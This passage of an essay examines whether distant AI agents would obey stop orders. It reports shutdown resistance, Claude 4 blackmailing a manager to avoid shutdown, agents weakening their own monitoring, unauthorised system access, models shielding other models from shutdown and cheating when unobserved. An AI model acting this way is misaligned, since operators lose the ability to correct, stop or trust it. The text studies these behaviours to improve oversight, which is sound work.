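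Thorstad thinks Palisade's results are weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. None of the models was doing anything harmful when the shutdown came, and the study covers a single task. He adds that most of the resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4, which other researchers already consider unusually risky, and that DeepMind's clearer instructions stopped three other leading models from resisting.

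His point about harm is the strongest of these. A model that keeps working on maths problems when told to shut down might well stop if it recognised that continuing would kill people. But it might also fail to recognise this, as a system with Carey's sign error would, and the maths test cannot show what would happen then. Blaming Grok 4 is less convincing, because GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did when nobody had mentioned shutdown in advance, and o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of runs despite an instruction to comply.

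Most of the faults that remote operators want to stop fall short of catastrophe. If a rover is drilling in the wrong place, its operators need it to stop in the middle of an ordinary task that seems to be going well, which is close to what Palisade tested. The last row of DeepMind's table suggests that operators would do better to send orders between tasks. That helps with a planned change of objective, but an urgent stop order will usually arrive while the agent is busy, and operators of a thirty-year survey may have no gap between tasks to wait for.

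### Newer models and real computers

All the models in these experiments date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to models on sale at the end of 2026. More recent evidence comes mainly from incidents and from tests of related behaviour.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and the company had no satisfying explanation for this.

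Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment had let them onto the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and the attack by Mythos 5 during a test at AISI, to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

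That second fault resembles what DeepMind found in Gemini's reasoning a year earlier, but this time it affected other people's computers. These cases involve limits that people had set in advance, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a model would obey an order to stop. They still matter for remote systems, which operate under such limits most of the time.

Behaviour also varies a great deal between situations. Mythos 5.2 often refused to attempt an escape in AISI's test, while Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated in peralice's, mostly when the prompt did not mention a benchmark. These results concern nearly the same system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. In guidelines quoted by cheema, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or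 not it thinks it is being observed. The cheating test suggests that it does not yet do so reliably.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest the models may be copying a human reluctance to harm others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, operators who relay commands through neighbouring satellites should be careful about letting one agent decide whether to pass on an order that would switch off another. A simple relay that forwards every authentic command would avoid this risk.

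### Whether trained compliance carries over

Developers can train a model to accept shutdown in situations they anticipate, but operators of a distant system also need it to comply in situations that nobody anticipated before launch. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Anthropic on how training carries over to new situations, starting from a test that had embarrassed the company in 2025.

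In that test, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a manager is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some Claude 4 models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Their reasoning again often centred on their assigned task. In one transcript, the model reasoned that decommissioning would end its ability to serve the goal it had been given.

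Kutasov and colleagues now attribute the behavior mostly to gaps in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave it no practice using software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rebellious machines. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Operators who give a spacecraft's model a mission name should therefore test it under that name.

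The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They counted the training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
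| The same kind of examples, with better reasoning about why | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training only on examples of the right behaviour helped surprisingly little. To improve the reasoning in the examples, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its answers, then removed the instruction before training. In the version that worked best, the model was instructed to be open about its uncertainty, argue loudly against rules it thought unjust, and leave the final decision to people. This is close to what operators want from a corrigible agent, which should tell them when an order looks mistaken but still carry it out.

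The advice conversations are the most interesting case because they are so unlike the test. In each one, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the model only gives advice. Before using the answers, the researchers had the model rewrite each one to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers.

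In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the material was not about blackmail. In experiments on smaller models, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make agents good at their tasks, and it could have undone the improvement.

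Training directly on the test scenarios gave less reassuring results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. A developer who showed operators only the blackmail score would have badly misled them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that the methods might work less well on more capable models.

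Even an improved model may comply for reasons that do not apply on a spacecraft. In one transcript from after the advice training, the model accepts its shutdown partly because emails show that the chief executive approved it and the security team knew about it, which the model takes as evidence of a legitimate process. A probe that receives one line of text, already hours old, would have no such evidence. A model that has learned to obey legitimate orders could reasonably ask for confirmation, and the reply might come too late. Designers could reduce this risk by having the protective layer verify the order's signature and tell the model that it is valid, and by explaining to the model before launch that genuine orders will be short.

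Examples do not fully determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. Examples of an agent stopping on request might teach a model to obey its operators, or to stop only when the request seems sensible. Most requests in a laboratory are sensible, so both lessons would usually produce the same behaviour there.

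In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on 3 December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and now puts more effort into finding the causes of misbehaviour and anticipating how training will affect alignment.

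The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many methods that barely carried over before finding some that did, and they do not claim that these would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. A stale order on a failing spacecraft is probably further from a model's training than an email about a shutdown, so operators should expect less carry-over than the table suggests until somebody measures it.

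### Testing an order that arrives late

In the maths test, the warning reached the model at once and described its present situation. A distant operator's order describes a situation that may have changed, which gives the model a new and sometimes valid reason to disobey. An experiment could measure this with a model that runs a simulated survey probe for several hundred steps and receives orders marked with the time of sending. The experimenters would vary three things:

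1. **The delay.** The same stop order is current, ten steps old or a hundred steps old.
2. **What has happened since.** Nothing has changed, stopping has become dangerous to the probe, or a faulty sensor wrongly makes it look dangerous.
3. **The rule given before launch.** There is no rule, a rule to obey stop orders, or a rule to obey them even when they seem out of date.

This makes 27 combinations. The measure should distinguish an agent that stops at once from one that saves its data first, asks for confirmation, carries on or interferes with the order, because Palisade and DeepMind distinguished these behaviors differently. The experimenters would need about 2,300 runs of each combination, or roughly 62,000 in all, to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence.

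Extra runs could test conflicting orders, such as when operators send a stop order and later withdraw it, but a relay delays the stop order so that it arrives last. An agent that follows the latest arrival will stop against its operators' wishes, while one that checks the sending times will continue. In other runs, experimenters could cut the link entirely and let the agent's permission lapse, to see whether it stops without being told and whether it tries to repair the receiver.

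The faulty sensor is probably the most informative part of the experiment. If a model refuses to stop just as often when the danger is imaginary as when it is real, operators can learn nothing from its refusals about whether the danger is real, and they should insist on obedience even if they occasionally lose a probe. If it refuses almost only when stopping would wreck the probe, they have some reason to let it use its judgement. They would still need to know how it behaves when its goal is wrong, which no sensor reading would reveal, so the experimenters should also repeat the runs with a model deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goal.
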